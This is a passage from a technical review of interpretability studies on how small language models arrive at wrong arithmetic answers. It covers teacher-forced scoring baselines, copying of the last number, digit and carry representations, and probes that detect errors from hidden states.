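Changing the hidden states had little effect on the answers. Zhang and colleagues steered the model at layer 24 along the direction that best predicted δ. At the strongest setting, δ moved the intended way in 68% of cases, but by only 0.12 nats on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6 nats. The leading answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and no final verdict changed in a small test of full generation.

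### From verdicts to numbers

The measurement of lead doesn't apply directly when a model replies with only the product, because the answer begins at the first token and no text separates it from the preference. Researchers can instead test at which digit the model rules out the correct number. In the invented example, 368 is favored over 378 by 0.45 nats before the model has written anything, a split of about 61% to 39%. That is far below the threshold of 2, but once the model has written "36", it can no longer produce 378.

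A product also has many possible wrong values, while δ compares only two answers. With more than two answers, commitment could mean that the same answer stays the most probable, that its margin over the runner-up is large, or that little probability is left for the other answers. Zhang and colleagues mention all three options but tested only tasks with two answers.

### Baselines for a commitment claim

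A high score for a wrong number is hard to interpret alone, because greedy decoding selected that number and it will usually outscore any alternative. Researchers need several comparisons to show that a model was committed to a wrong answer rather than only slightly more likely to produce it than another.

| What to score | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer, replayed | 368 for 27 × 14 | Whether forced scoring reproduces the probabilities from generation |
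| The correct answer | 378 for 27 × 14 | How far the correct answer fell behind |
| Another wrong answer of equal length | 358 for 27 × 14 | Whether the model favoured 368 in particular |
| Problems the model gets right, scored identically | 351 for 27 × 13 | Whether wrong answers differ from right ones |

The replay catches technical faults. For instance, if the software splits "368" into different tokens from those the model generated, the forced score will be for a different sequence.

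Scoring another wrong answer helps show whether the model prefers 368 in particular. If 368 scored 3 nats higher than 378, but 358 and 388 scored nearly as high as 368, the model would have given the correct answer a low probability without strongly preferring any particular wrong one. The answers should have the same number of tokens because every additional token lowers the score.

Without correctly answered items, researchers can mistake a general property of the model for a property of its errors. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) checks for this by repeating a test for late commitment to an answer's plus or minus sign on plain subtractions, where 237 of 240 replies had the correct sign. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* makes a similar comparison using 800 three-digit additions, half answered correctly and half incorrectly.

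*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect token across layers on factual prompts, and reports the correct token's share of their combined probability. In correct runs of Llama 3.2 3B, this share rose from 0.50 at the first layer to between 0.76 and 0.79 at the last. In incorrect runs, it fell as low as 0.13, at which point the incorrect token was nearly seven times as probable as the correct one.

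### Probability left on the right answer

A model can give a wrong answer while still assigning considerable probability to the correct one. Yeom and colleagues measured how often this happens on factual questions. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a correct answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

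Such failures made up 16% to 33% of wrong answers in instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 47% in models with 70 billion or more. This suggests that larger models more often err despite having the answer available. But the measure counts only first tokens. In roughly four-fifths of the failures, the model began with a correct token and then continued incorrectly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is therefore weak evidence that the model favoured Adam Smith.

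The same measure would be misleading for numbers written digit by digit. In the invented example, 368 and 378 both start with 3, so the correct answer would appear to have a probability of 0.95, but its continuation score is 0.30. The two measures would agree if the model had a single token for each three-digit number.

Errors in which even the first token was wrong are more informative, but they made up only 3% to 9% of all errors in models up to 9 billion parameters. In these cases, the wrong token ranked first with an average probability of 0.31 to 0.46, so the model was often far from certain. This probability rose with size in instruction-tuned models, reaching 0.57 in Qwen2.5-72B, but stayed near 0.30 in models without instruction tuning.

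Yeom and colleagues also compared these errors with correct answers for which the total was at least 0.2. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. Part of this difference follows from greedy decoding, which always picks a token with a probability above 0.5, so no correct token in the errors could have had a probability that high.

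### Copying the last number

Teacher forcing can also test how written reasoning affects an answer. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 500 GSM8K word problems. The models normally wrote their reasoning, then a marker, then the final answer. Liu gave the models altered versions of this reasoning and let them generate only what followed the marker.

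These tests used problems that each model had originally solved. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly. The set of problems differs slightly between rows.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Other numbers altered, correct answer kept | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Other numbers kept, correct answer replaced | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
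| Text cut off before the correct answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Errors in the intermediate numbers hardly mattered as long as the correct answer was still in the text. When a wrong number replaced the correct answer, Qwen and Llama returned that number more than 90% of the time. The models did better when the number was removed than when it was wrong, which shows that they could sometimes finish the calculation but copied a number when one was available.

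Copying depends on how the wrong number is presented as well as where it appears. After complete and correct reasoning, Liu added a sentence that presented a wrong number as the answer, and Qwen and Llama copied it in 87% to 95% of cases. When Liu added only the number, the rates fell to 45% for Qwen and 26% for Llama. The larger Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong number only 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 5% to 32% of cases, depending on the kind of number. Strong copying may therefore be mainly a weakness of the smallest models.

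Without any forced text, the final answer matched the last number in the reasoning 96% to 97% of the time. On problems the models got wrong, the rate was 94.5% for Qwen, 95.7% for Llama and 90.5% for Gemma. The paper's summary gives 95% to 96% for wrong answers, a range that excludes Gemma's rate. These matches are weaker evidence of copying than the forced tests, because a model that miscalculates in its last step and then reports the result would produce the same match.

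The row with unaltered reasoning sets a ceiling for the forced tests. A model that fails to give the correct answer after reading unaltered reasoning is reacting to the forced format, so its failures under altered reasoning are hard to interpret. Liu required at least 80% on this check and excluded Gemma, which scored 58% to 59%, from the main analyses of answer position and added wrong numbers. On the problems where Gemma passed, it copied an added wrong number in only 12% to 19% of cases.

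The paper gives Gemma's ceiling in the main test as 60.4% in one place and 99.7% in another. Having the correct answer present raised Gemma's accuracy by 54 percentage points, which is 90% of the lower ceiling but 54% of the higher one. The claim that all three models depend on copying to a similar degree therefore relies on the lower figure. The forced reasoning would count as a replay only if the model wrote it, but the paper describes it as the model's own in one appendix and as written by humans in another.

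The results for Qwen and Llama limit what we can conclude from a forced wrong answer. If a model's supposed reasoning contains a wrong number and the model repeats it, the text may have caused the answer, even if the model was not already likely to give that number.

### Replaying reasoning on additions

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, replayed complete solutions to addition problems, including wrong ones, to compare two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's developers trained the earlier version on example responses, then produced the final version by training it further on preferences and on tasks with automatically checked answers.

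Each version first wrote step-by-step solutions to 100 additions of two- or four-digit numbers. Dalton then forced part or all of a solution and scored the correct answer. For the partial solutions, a short cue asked for the answer at that point. These are the results when each version read its own solutions:

| Reasoning supplied | Score, earlier version | Accuracy, earlier version | Score, final version | Accuracy, final version |
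|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 99% | −0.39 | 98% |
| First third | −3.67 | not tested | −8.00 | not tested |
| First two thirds | −6.83 | 19% | −10.16 | 17% |
| All | −1.18 | 89% | −1.00 | 95% |

Both versions could answer nearly all of these additions without reasoning, yet the correct answer became very improbable partway through a solution. A score of −6.83 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 900. The unfinished text probably led the models to give a partial result, such as the sum of one column. A low score at a midpoint therefore doesn't show that a model can't find the answer.

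The mean score of −1.18 in the last row corresponds to a probability of 0.31, which seems low for a model that got 89% of the answers right. A few extremely low scores can pull down the mean even when most answers are highly probable.

The wrong solutions test most closely whether a model commits to an error. On ten problems, the earlier version wrote a wrong solution even though both versions answered correctly when they replied directly. When given the complete wrong solution, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, while the final version repeated it on seven and gave the correct answer on three. The written steps clearly influenced the answers, but the copying that Liu found could account for some of the repeats. Replaying the solutions with the last number removed would help separate the two explanations.

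In another experiment, Dalton had three versions of the model read solutions to 77 four- or six-digit additions, written by themselves and by each other, and asked for the answer after each step. Dalton counted an answer as committed only if it was correct at that point and at every later one. Halfway through, the reader had committed to an answer in at most 19% of solutions for any pairing of writer and reader. By the end, the share ranged from 40% to 84% across pairings.

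These late commitments don't contradict the early ones in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. A model can guess which of two sums is greater from the size of the numbers, but it can't guess all the digits of a long sum that way. Dalton's definition of commitment also differs in requiring a correct answer, so a model that consistently favors a wrong number never counts as committed.

Dalton also used forced scores on 73 problems that both versions answered correctly, comparing the correct answer with one that differed by a single digit, as if a carry had changed. Steering along a direction that predicted carries changed the gap between the two scores by less than 0.01 nats relative to random directions. Although the direction carried information about the sum, steering along it had no detectable effect on which answer the model preferred.

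### When the answer becomes readable

Probes can test whether a model's hidden states contain the correct value, whereas scores show which answer the model assigns the highest probability. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The problems were chains of single-digit sums such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt included three solved examples to show how to write out the steps.

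A separate probe predicted each variable's value at every token position and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the problem text identified A in only 18% of cases, compared with at least 97% once the model was writing its steps. For B, which takes one addition, the figures were 51% and 100%. The other models showed the same pattern, with the final value becoming readable only as they worked through the problem.

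Kudo and colleagues then patched activations between pairs of problems. Patching the written steps could change Qwen2.5-7B's final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the original question had little effect. The most recent relevant equation mattered most. This fits Liu's results, although Qwen2.5-7B still has to add two numbers after reading "A = 1 + 5, A =", whereas Liu's models could find the finished answer in the text.

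The experiment can't show when a model forms an answer that it has to give immediately, because a model that can write out its steps doesn't need to compute the result in advance. The models also solved nearly all the problems, so there were few errors to study. In the wrong replies from Llama 3.2 3B, the probes often found the correct value at an earlier step, but Kudo and colleagues could not explain why the model then lost it.

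### Which studies used which baselines

The studies that used forced text or probabilities each cover some of the comparisons needed for a commitment claim.

| Study | Own answer | Correct answer | Another wrong answer | Correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does a Language Model Commit?* | Scored | Scored | None, as only two answers were possible | Scored identically |
| Yeom and colleagues | First token | First token | Not tested | Matched by probability on the correct answer |
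| Liu | Reasoning forced, possibly not the model's own | Forced within the reasoning | Forced within the reasoning | Used for all the main forced tests |
| Dalton | Reasoning replayed | Scored | Scored, on correct items only | Averaged together with wrong ones in the replay |

None of these studies applied all four comparisons to the same set of sums or products. Dalton's study comes closest. It used numerical answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, but scored a competing wrong number only on problems the model got right. Zhang and colleagues scored right and wrong replies in the same way, but their models chose between two verdicts instead of giving a number as the final answer.

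The missing experiment would take little compute, since each problem needs only one generated answer and one forced pass per candidate number. Recording the gap at every digit would also let researchers distinguish a model that strongly favours a particular wrong product from one that narrowly picks the wrong digit.

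## The internal steps that produce a wrong number

When a small model answers an addition problem directly, the whole calculation takes place in its hidden states. On paper, the ones column of 347 + 256 gives 13, so 1 carries into the tens. The tens column then gives 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so another 1 carries into the hundreds, and the answer is 603.

None of the studies below traced such a carry through every layer of one model. But experiments on other sums suggest a likely sequence for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers (numbered from 0) and a single token for each number up to 999:

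1. In roughly the first half of the layers, the positions of 347 and 256 hold codes for their own digits.
2. At layers 15 and 16, the model copies both numbers to the last position in the prompt.
3. Over the next eight layers or so, it combines their digits there.
4. Around layer 24, the result becomes readable at that position.

Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the hidden state at each position separately.

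### Numbers stored as digits

A model could store 603 as a single quantity, slightly larger than 602, or as three separate digits. The two formats should lead to different errors. Noise in a single quantity would produce a near miss such as 602 or 604, while noise in one digit could produce 653.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, so the last digit was right. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The wrong answers resemble the right one more in their digits than in their value.

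The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It chose the wrong number as the larger in 6% of cases when the ones digit differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared each number as a single quantity, it should have made far fewer errors when the numbers differed by several hundred than when they differed by a few units.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit as a point on a circle. For a digit d in base b, the point is

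(cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)),

so in base 10 the digits 9 and 0 are neighbors. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from layer 3 onwards. Base 5 gave 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. Mistral 7B reads numbers one digit at a time and Llama doesn't, so tokenization alone can't explain the digit codes.

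Probes used to read the whole number from a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The test is demanding because the circle has to hold up to 2,000 distinct points, and the result doesn't rule out a rougher code for magnitude alongside the digits. Such a code would be consistent with small models giving products of roughly the right size.

Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses the digit codes by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotating the code for one digit by half a circle. Rotating the tens digit should turn 7 into 2 and produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% of the time for the tens digit and 15% for the ones and hundreds. About half the answers were at least close to it. When they instead treated the number as a single quantity and made an equivalent change along a straight line, the model gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.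 The digit codes therefore influence the answer, but the model may also use other codes, or may have moved some of the information elsewhere before layer 3, where they made the change.

Digit codes alone don't explain why a particular digit goes wrong. In the example above, the ones column adds up to 23 and the tens column to 11. If the model carried 1 instead of 2 into the tens, it would get 823. No wrong carry could produce 633, because the hundreds digits already add up to 7. That answer needs another explanation, such as a misread digit.

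### Calculation at the last position

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least computation that Llama 3 8B needs to add three numbers from 0 to 100. They replaced each token's hidden state in the early layers with its average over other problems that had the same token in the same position. The average preserves the number itself and the format of the problem but removes any information about the other numbers. Replacing the hidden states in the first 15 layers hardly affected accuracy, but extending this to the 16th layer destroyed it.

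They then blocked most of the attention in the remaining layers, so that only the last position could attend to the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. This reduced model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model had solved. Five of the 64 attention heads in those two layers were enough to keep accuracy at 95.5%. Three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

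Mamidanna and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into token scores, as if it were the last layer's output, to see when the result formed. The right answer began to appear reliably among the top three tokens around layer 24. If 347 + 256 follows the same course, the model has only about eight layers after receiving the numbers to compute the sum, including both carries.

The evidence is strongest for addition problems that the model gets right. The 99.5% figure excludes problems that the full model failed, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers come from the same steps. The same reduced model kept only 71% of the correct multiplication answers in Llama 3 8B and 50% in Llama 3.1 8B, and nearly all of its answers to word problems were wrong. Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, needed more layers to move the numbers and had less distinct stages. Mamidanna and colleagues did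 not test Qwen or Gemma models, which split numbers into digits.

*Modular Arithmetic* identifies MLP neurons in these later layers whose activity depends on the digits in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the ones. The researchers replaced the activity of those neurons with activity from another problem. In one example, inserting the ones-column activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 changed the answer from 578 to 573, as expected.

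Across 200 additions, this kind of replacement made Llama 3 8B give exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The columns were only partly separate. Replacing the ones activity raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the ones and tens digits replaced. Together, the groups of neurons covered about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer on average.

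*Modular Arithmetic* used sums without carries for these tests, so each column could be solved independently. The results are evidence that the models process columns separately, but they don't show how the models carry a digit from one column to the next.

### How a carry goes wrong

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries by having Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers 10,000 times without written working. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to anticipate each carry.

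For any column, let r be the sum of its digits and c the carry coming in from the right. The correct digit is

s = (r + c) mod 10.

Wen and colleagues define the carry potential Φ as the amount that all the columns to the right contribute:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 347 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones digits to 13. The potential for the hundreds column is therefore 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, and the carry is 1. For the tens column it is 1.3, and the carry is again 1.

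Their explanation of errors is that the model holds a slightly noisy estimate of Φ. An estimate of 0.98 instead of 1.03 would round down to 0, and the model would write 5 as the first digit instead of 6. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers lost carries and the second covers extra ones.

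Wen and colleagues estimated the noise, σ, at about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B. As an illustration, that value would give the carry into the hundreds in 347 + 256 a 27% chance of being wrong and the carry into the tens almost none. A real model would do much better on such a short sum. The estimate comes from far longer sums, in which the first and last columns didn't follow the same pattern as the columns in between. The noise also increased when more numbers were added together, to about 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

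Wen and colleagues infer the hidden error from the output by assuming that the model added the digits in each column correctly. A digit that is one too low then implies a lost carry, and a digit that is one too high implies an extra carry (9 and 0 count as neighbors). At the fifth digit of the sum, 657 of 705 errors (93.2%) were off by one, compared with the 22% expected if the wrong digits were random.

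That share doesn't prove that carries caused 93.2% of the errors, since a small slip in the column sum would look the same. Wen and colleagues tested their assumption with a probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe identified the column sum, out of 28 possible values, in 89% of cases, so the sum was usually available in the hidden state, although some errors probably did start with a slip in the sum.

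The location of the errors is better evidence for the carry explanation. Error rates rose sharply when Φ was near a whole number and were lowest about halfway between whole numbers, as the formula predicts. The fitted curve explained 80% of the variation in error rates for Qwen3-4B, and at least 70% for Gemma-3-4B and for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers.

In another test, Wen and colleagues used probes to estimate the column sum and the carry for each digit, then recalculated any digit that was inconsistent with the estimates. After this correction, 86.7% of digits were right. Supplying the true column sum raised the figure to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%, so the carry was the less reliable of the two. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, information about both became much easier to read at layer 24. The gains appeared first in the output of the attention heads, which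 suggests that the heads bring the carry information together.

Much larger models make similar errors. Bie and colleagues call an error a close carry if the first wrong digit is one too low and the column to its right adds up to 10, or one too high and that column adds up to 9. For example, answering 503 to 347 + 256 is a close carry, because the tens column adds up to 10 with the carry from the ones column, and the hundreds digit should be 6. Close carries and misaligned numbers together accounted for 55.6% to 92.4% of errors, depending on the model. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

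Bie and colleagues also found that close carries failed largely independently of each other. If each has a probability p of failing, a sum with n close carries has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being correct. With p = 2% and ten close carries, that chance is 82%. Independent failures fit the idea of random noise near a threshold, although the researchers did not examine hidden states.

Limited lookahead is another possible cause. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes close-carry errors to models failing to anticipate carries that set off further carries. In 347 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry only because the ones column carries into the tens. A model that looked just one column ahead would miss the carry into the hundreds.

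Comparing 347 + 256 with 352 + 251 could separate the two explanations. Both sums equal 603 and have a carry potential of 1.03 for the hundreds, but in 352 + 251 the tens digits add up to 10 without a carry from the ones. Noise should make both sums equally hard, while limited lookahead should affect only 347 + 256.

The noise model does not fit multiplication in small models. Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers and got an R² of −1.74, worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Carry potentials are much larger in multiplication, reaching 17 in 99 × 99, and errors in the intermediate products may hide any pattern. Accuracy still generally fell as the number of columns with a carry rose.

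A model trained only to multiply did make the expected kind of carry errors. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a network with 4.8 million parameters that got 89% of products exactly right when spaces separated the digits, but 1% without them. In the versions that learned the task, the hidden states encoded each incoming carry as an angle on a ring, and activation patching confirmed that the network used this encoding. Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one. General-purpose models may make less regular errors because they haven't learned a complete procedure for multiplication.

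### Competing accounts of the calculation

Some researchers doubt that models use anything like column addition. According to Bie and colleagues' summary, Nikankin and colleagues found, mainly in Llama models, that an arithmetic prompt activates several independent and individually flawed mechanisms, each of which adds some support for the right answer. *Modular Arithmetic* describes them as a "bag of heuristics", in which neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers or the result. The model would then give a wrong answer when that answer happens to get more total support than the right one. Errors should therefore depend on the particular numbers, and sums with the same carry potential could have quite different error rates.

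The evidence for column circuits doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the model relies on many separate heuristics. A neuron that responds to 7 + 1 in the ones column could be part of an orderly circuit for that column, or it could be one of those heuristics.

*Modular Arithmetic* cites a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two parallel pathways, one for the approximate size of a result and one for its last digit. If the first pathway were imprecise, the model would give answers of about the right size with the correct last digit, such as 593 or 613 instead of 603.

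In other accounts, models represent numbers as combinations of waves. Bolton and colleagues summarize a 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Phi-2, in which slow waves encoded approximate size and fast waves encoded remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even. In a related account, models represent numbers on a helix and add two numbers by combining their helices. These accounts overlap with Levy and Geva's, because a circle for the ones digit is a wave that repeats every ten numbers.

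Wave codes could explain errors that preserve parity. A digit's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together identify it. If the model keeps the first remainder but loses the second, a correct 4 can become 0, 2, 6 or 8, but not an odd digit. This matches the parity pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits but doesn't explain why the Llama and Gemma models lacked it.

Waves in a model's hidden states are weak evidence that the model calculates with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found wave structure across language models generally, but a linear probe could separate the remainders only in models with certain combinations of training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer.

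The accounts lead to different expectations about wrong answers to 347 + 256. Most of these examples are inferences from the accounts, not published predictions.

| Account | Expected errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy carry | First wrong digit off by one, mainly when Φ is near a whole number | 503 or 593 |
| Separate digit codes | One wrong digit, by any amount | 653 |
| Collection of heuristics | Errors tied to particular pairs of numbers | No typical answer |
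| Approximate size plus last digit | Right last digit and roughly the right size | 593 or 613 |
| Waves | Wrong digits that keep a remainder, such as parity | 623 |

The answer 593 fits two of the accounts. Column addition gives 593 if it drops the carry from the ones altogether, and 503 if it drops only the carry into the hundreds. Wen and colleagues stopped each reply at its first wrong digit, so their data can't distinguish these answers, which both begin with 5. Recording complete wrong answers to many sums would help show how often each kind of failure occurs.

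### Computing a result and checking it

A model can also compute a sum correctly and still approve a wrong result. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, showed this with four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short word problems with worked solutions and judged whether the reasoning was valid. For example, a solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 but conclude that Jane has 13 apples. Every problem involved adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum, and each wrong result was another number from 10 to 19.

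Some solutions had the error only in the equation, while others repeated it in the final answer, so that 5 + 8 = 16 led to 16 apples. A model got credit only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted a matching correct one.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Error repeated in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
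| Phi-3-mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the correct result every time when they had to complete the equations themselves, so they could add 5 and 8. They failed on repeated errors because they were mostly checking whether the two written numbers matched.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the equation's result and the final answer agree. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they took the attention patterns of six such heads from solutions where the two numbers differed, amplified them about threefold, and inserted them while the model read solutions with the same error in both places. The model then detected many more of the errors. Similar changes had a similar effect in the other three models.

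The parts of the network that computed the sum were mostly in higher layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct result only in those layers, after the comparison had taken place. This difference in depth is called the validation gap, and it may explain why the correct result didn't affect the model's verdict.

Depth doesn't explain all the differences between models. Phi-3-mini caught the most repeated errors and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the fewest, yet probes had moderate success in the middle layers of both. A model can apparently have a result available in time for the check and not use it. Bertolazzi and colleagues also used an approximate method to find the circuits, so they may have missed some components.

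To bridge the gap, the researchers added Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result to layer 1 at the second digit. Suppose the stated result is 16 and the correct one is 13. The model reads 16 as two tokens, so after reading the 1, it is already predicting the next digit, which should be 3. The added state probably makes that prediction available when the model reads the 6.

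Bertolazzi and colleagues report that accuracy on repeated errors improved by "around 81%". They presumably mean percentage points, since a relative increase of 81% would raise accuracy from 12.4% to only about 22%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone didn't fall markedly. The same approach using different layers also produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-mini and a smaller gain in Llama 3.2 3B.

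The intervention improves checking but not calculation. The models could already add the numbers, and the added hidden state changed only their verdicts on solutions someone else had supplied. It might not help with a confabulated product, because a model that computed the same wrong number again would find no error when comparing it with its answer. If the reply is only a number, the consistency heads also have no second number to compare it with.

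## Detecting wrong answers from hidden states

If a model's hidden states differ when it is about to write a wrong digit, a program that reads them, called a probe, could flag the error before a user sees it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, by Yucheng Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zürich, tested this on three-digit additions by Gemma 2 2B. The best probes classified about 95% of answers correctly as right or wrong. Other probes usually found the correct digit even when the model wrote a different one, so the model may have computed the right answer before writing a wrong one.

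Sun and colleagues gave Gemma two solved examples and asked for each new sum as a complete equation, such as 347+256=603. They recorded the hidden state in each of Gemma's 26 layers at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so the probes only had to predict the hundreds digit, which was wrong in nearly all of Gemma's incorrect sums.

Gemma got 98.6% of these addition problems right, so a random sample would have contained too few errors to study. The researchers therefore selected 800 problems, half of them answered wrongly, with equal numbers for each hundreds digit the model wrote. They trained the probes on 560 problems and tested them on the other 240. Both numbers in each problem were at least 100 and their sum was below 1,000, so the sum's hundreds digit was always between 2 and 9. Guessing would get this digit right about 12.5% of the time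 and would correctly classify half of the answers as right or wrong.

### Reading a digit as an angle

The circular probe in this study converts a hidden state x into an angle and the angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

ŷ = 10θ / 2π

Training sets the two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂. Their dot products with x are the vertical and horizontal coordinates of a point, and atan2 gives the point's angle around the origin, from 0 to 2π. Each digit gets a tenth of the circle, or 36°.

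Suppose the probe computes w₁·x = −1.1 and w₂·x = −1.7 (invented values) from the hidden state for 347 + 256. Both coordinates are negative, so the point lies in the third quarter of the circle, at about 213° or 3.72 radians. The formula gives 10 × 3.72 / 6.28 ≈ 5.9, which rounds to 6, the correct hundreds digit. Doubling both coordinates would give the same digit, because the formula uses only the angle.

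Sun and colleagues compared the circular probe with three others. An ordinary regression, which predicts the digit from a single weighted sum, did poorly at every layer. Logistic regression, with a separate weight vector for each digit, and a small neural network did about as well as the circular probe. In the last four or five layers, all three were about 92% accurate at identifying the digit the model was about to write.

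A single weighted sum can't put points on a circle in order, so its failure is consistent with a circular code like the one Levy and Geva found for numbers in the prompt. Their probes, which weren't trained on number words, also correctly identified up to 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" when they were written as words, so the code doesn't depend entirely on written digits.

A circular probe doesn't work on every model that handles numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, such a probe identified the last digit of 84% of numbers in a model trained on nine-digit additions, but only 11% in one trained on three-digit additions, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

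### Comparing the written digit with the true one

Sun and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the same hidden states to predict the hundreds digit of the correct sum. These probes were also more than 90% accurate in the later layers. A probe that always predicted the digit in the model's answer would have been 50% accurate, because half of the answers were wrong. To reach 90%, a probe had to predict the true digit for at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it made no mistakes on the right ones.

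The two kinds of probe together make an error detector:

1. One probe predicts the digit the model is about to write, for example 5.
2. The other predicts the digit of the correct sum, for example 6.
3. If the digits differ, the detector flags an error.

If either probe misreads a digit when the model's answer is right, the detector usually raises a false alarm. When the answer is wrong, the detector often flags it despite a misreading, because the digits the two probes read may still differ.

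The researchers built three versions of this detector, using circular probes, logistic regressions and neural networks. They also trained a neural network directly on right-or-wrong labels. For a fifth detector, they trained two circular probes jointly and passed the difference between their angles through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. These probes no longer have to read digits. Equal angles give 0.5, which is undecided, so training has to separate the angles even for right answers.

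All five detectors were close to guessing in the early layers, and most exceeded 90% accuracy in the later ones. The best accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 95.8% when the prompt contained one solved example and 94.6% when it contained none. With only 240 test problems, differences of two or three points between detectors may be due to chance.

The results were similar for the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini, for a mixture of additions and subtractions, and for additions with numbers of up to five digits. In all of these tests, a detector could still be partly recognizing difficult questions instead of wrong answers.

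Accuracy on a balanced set is a poor guide to how useful the flags would be in practice. Gemma gets about 10 of every 1,000 such sums wrong. A detector that correctly classified 95% of both right and wrong answers would catch nearly all of those 10, but it would also flag about 50 of the 990 right answers. About five out of six flags would be false alarms. The detector would be more useful on problems where errors are common.

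### Whether the model has the right answer

A probe for the correct sum might combine the two numbers itself, as Yadav's probe for the size of a product might. How to interpret the sum probe's accuracy depends on how much of the addition the model has done before the probe reads the hidden state.

Sun and colleagues tested this by training neural-network probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers in the question:

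| Digit | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tens | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Ones | 95.0% | 100% |

Most of the digits were available at layer 5, but the probes for the correct sum did well only in much later layers. If those probes had been adding the numbers themselves, they should have done well early too. The model had apparently done some useful computation in the layers between.

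But the check doesn't show that the model had finished the sum. A probe trained on 560 examples may be unable to learn addition from six separate digits but still able to complete a calculation that is nearly done. In 347 + 256, for instance, a later layer might hold the hundreds-column sum, 3 + 2 = 5, and a weak signal that 1 carries over. The probe would then only have to combine the two, which is much easier than adding the original numbers.

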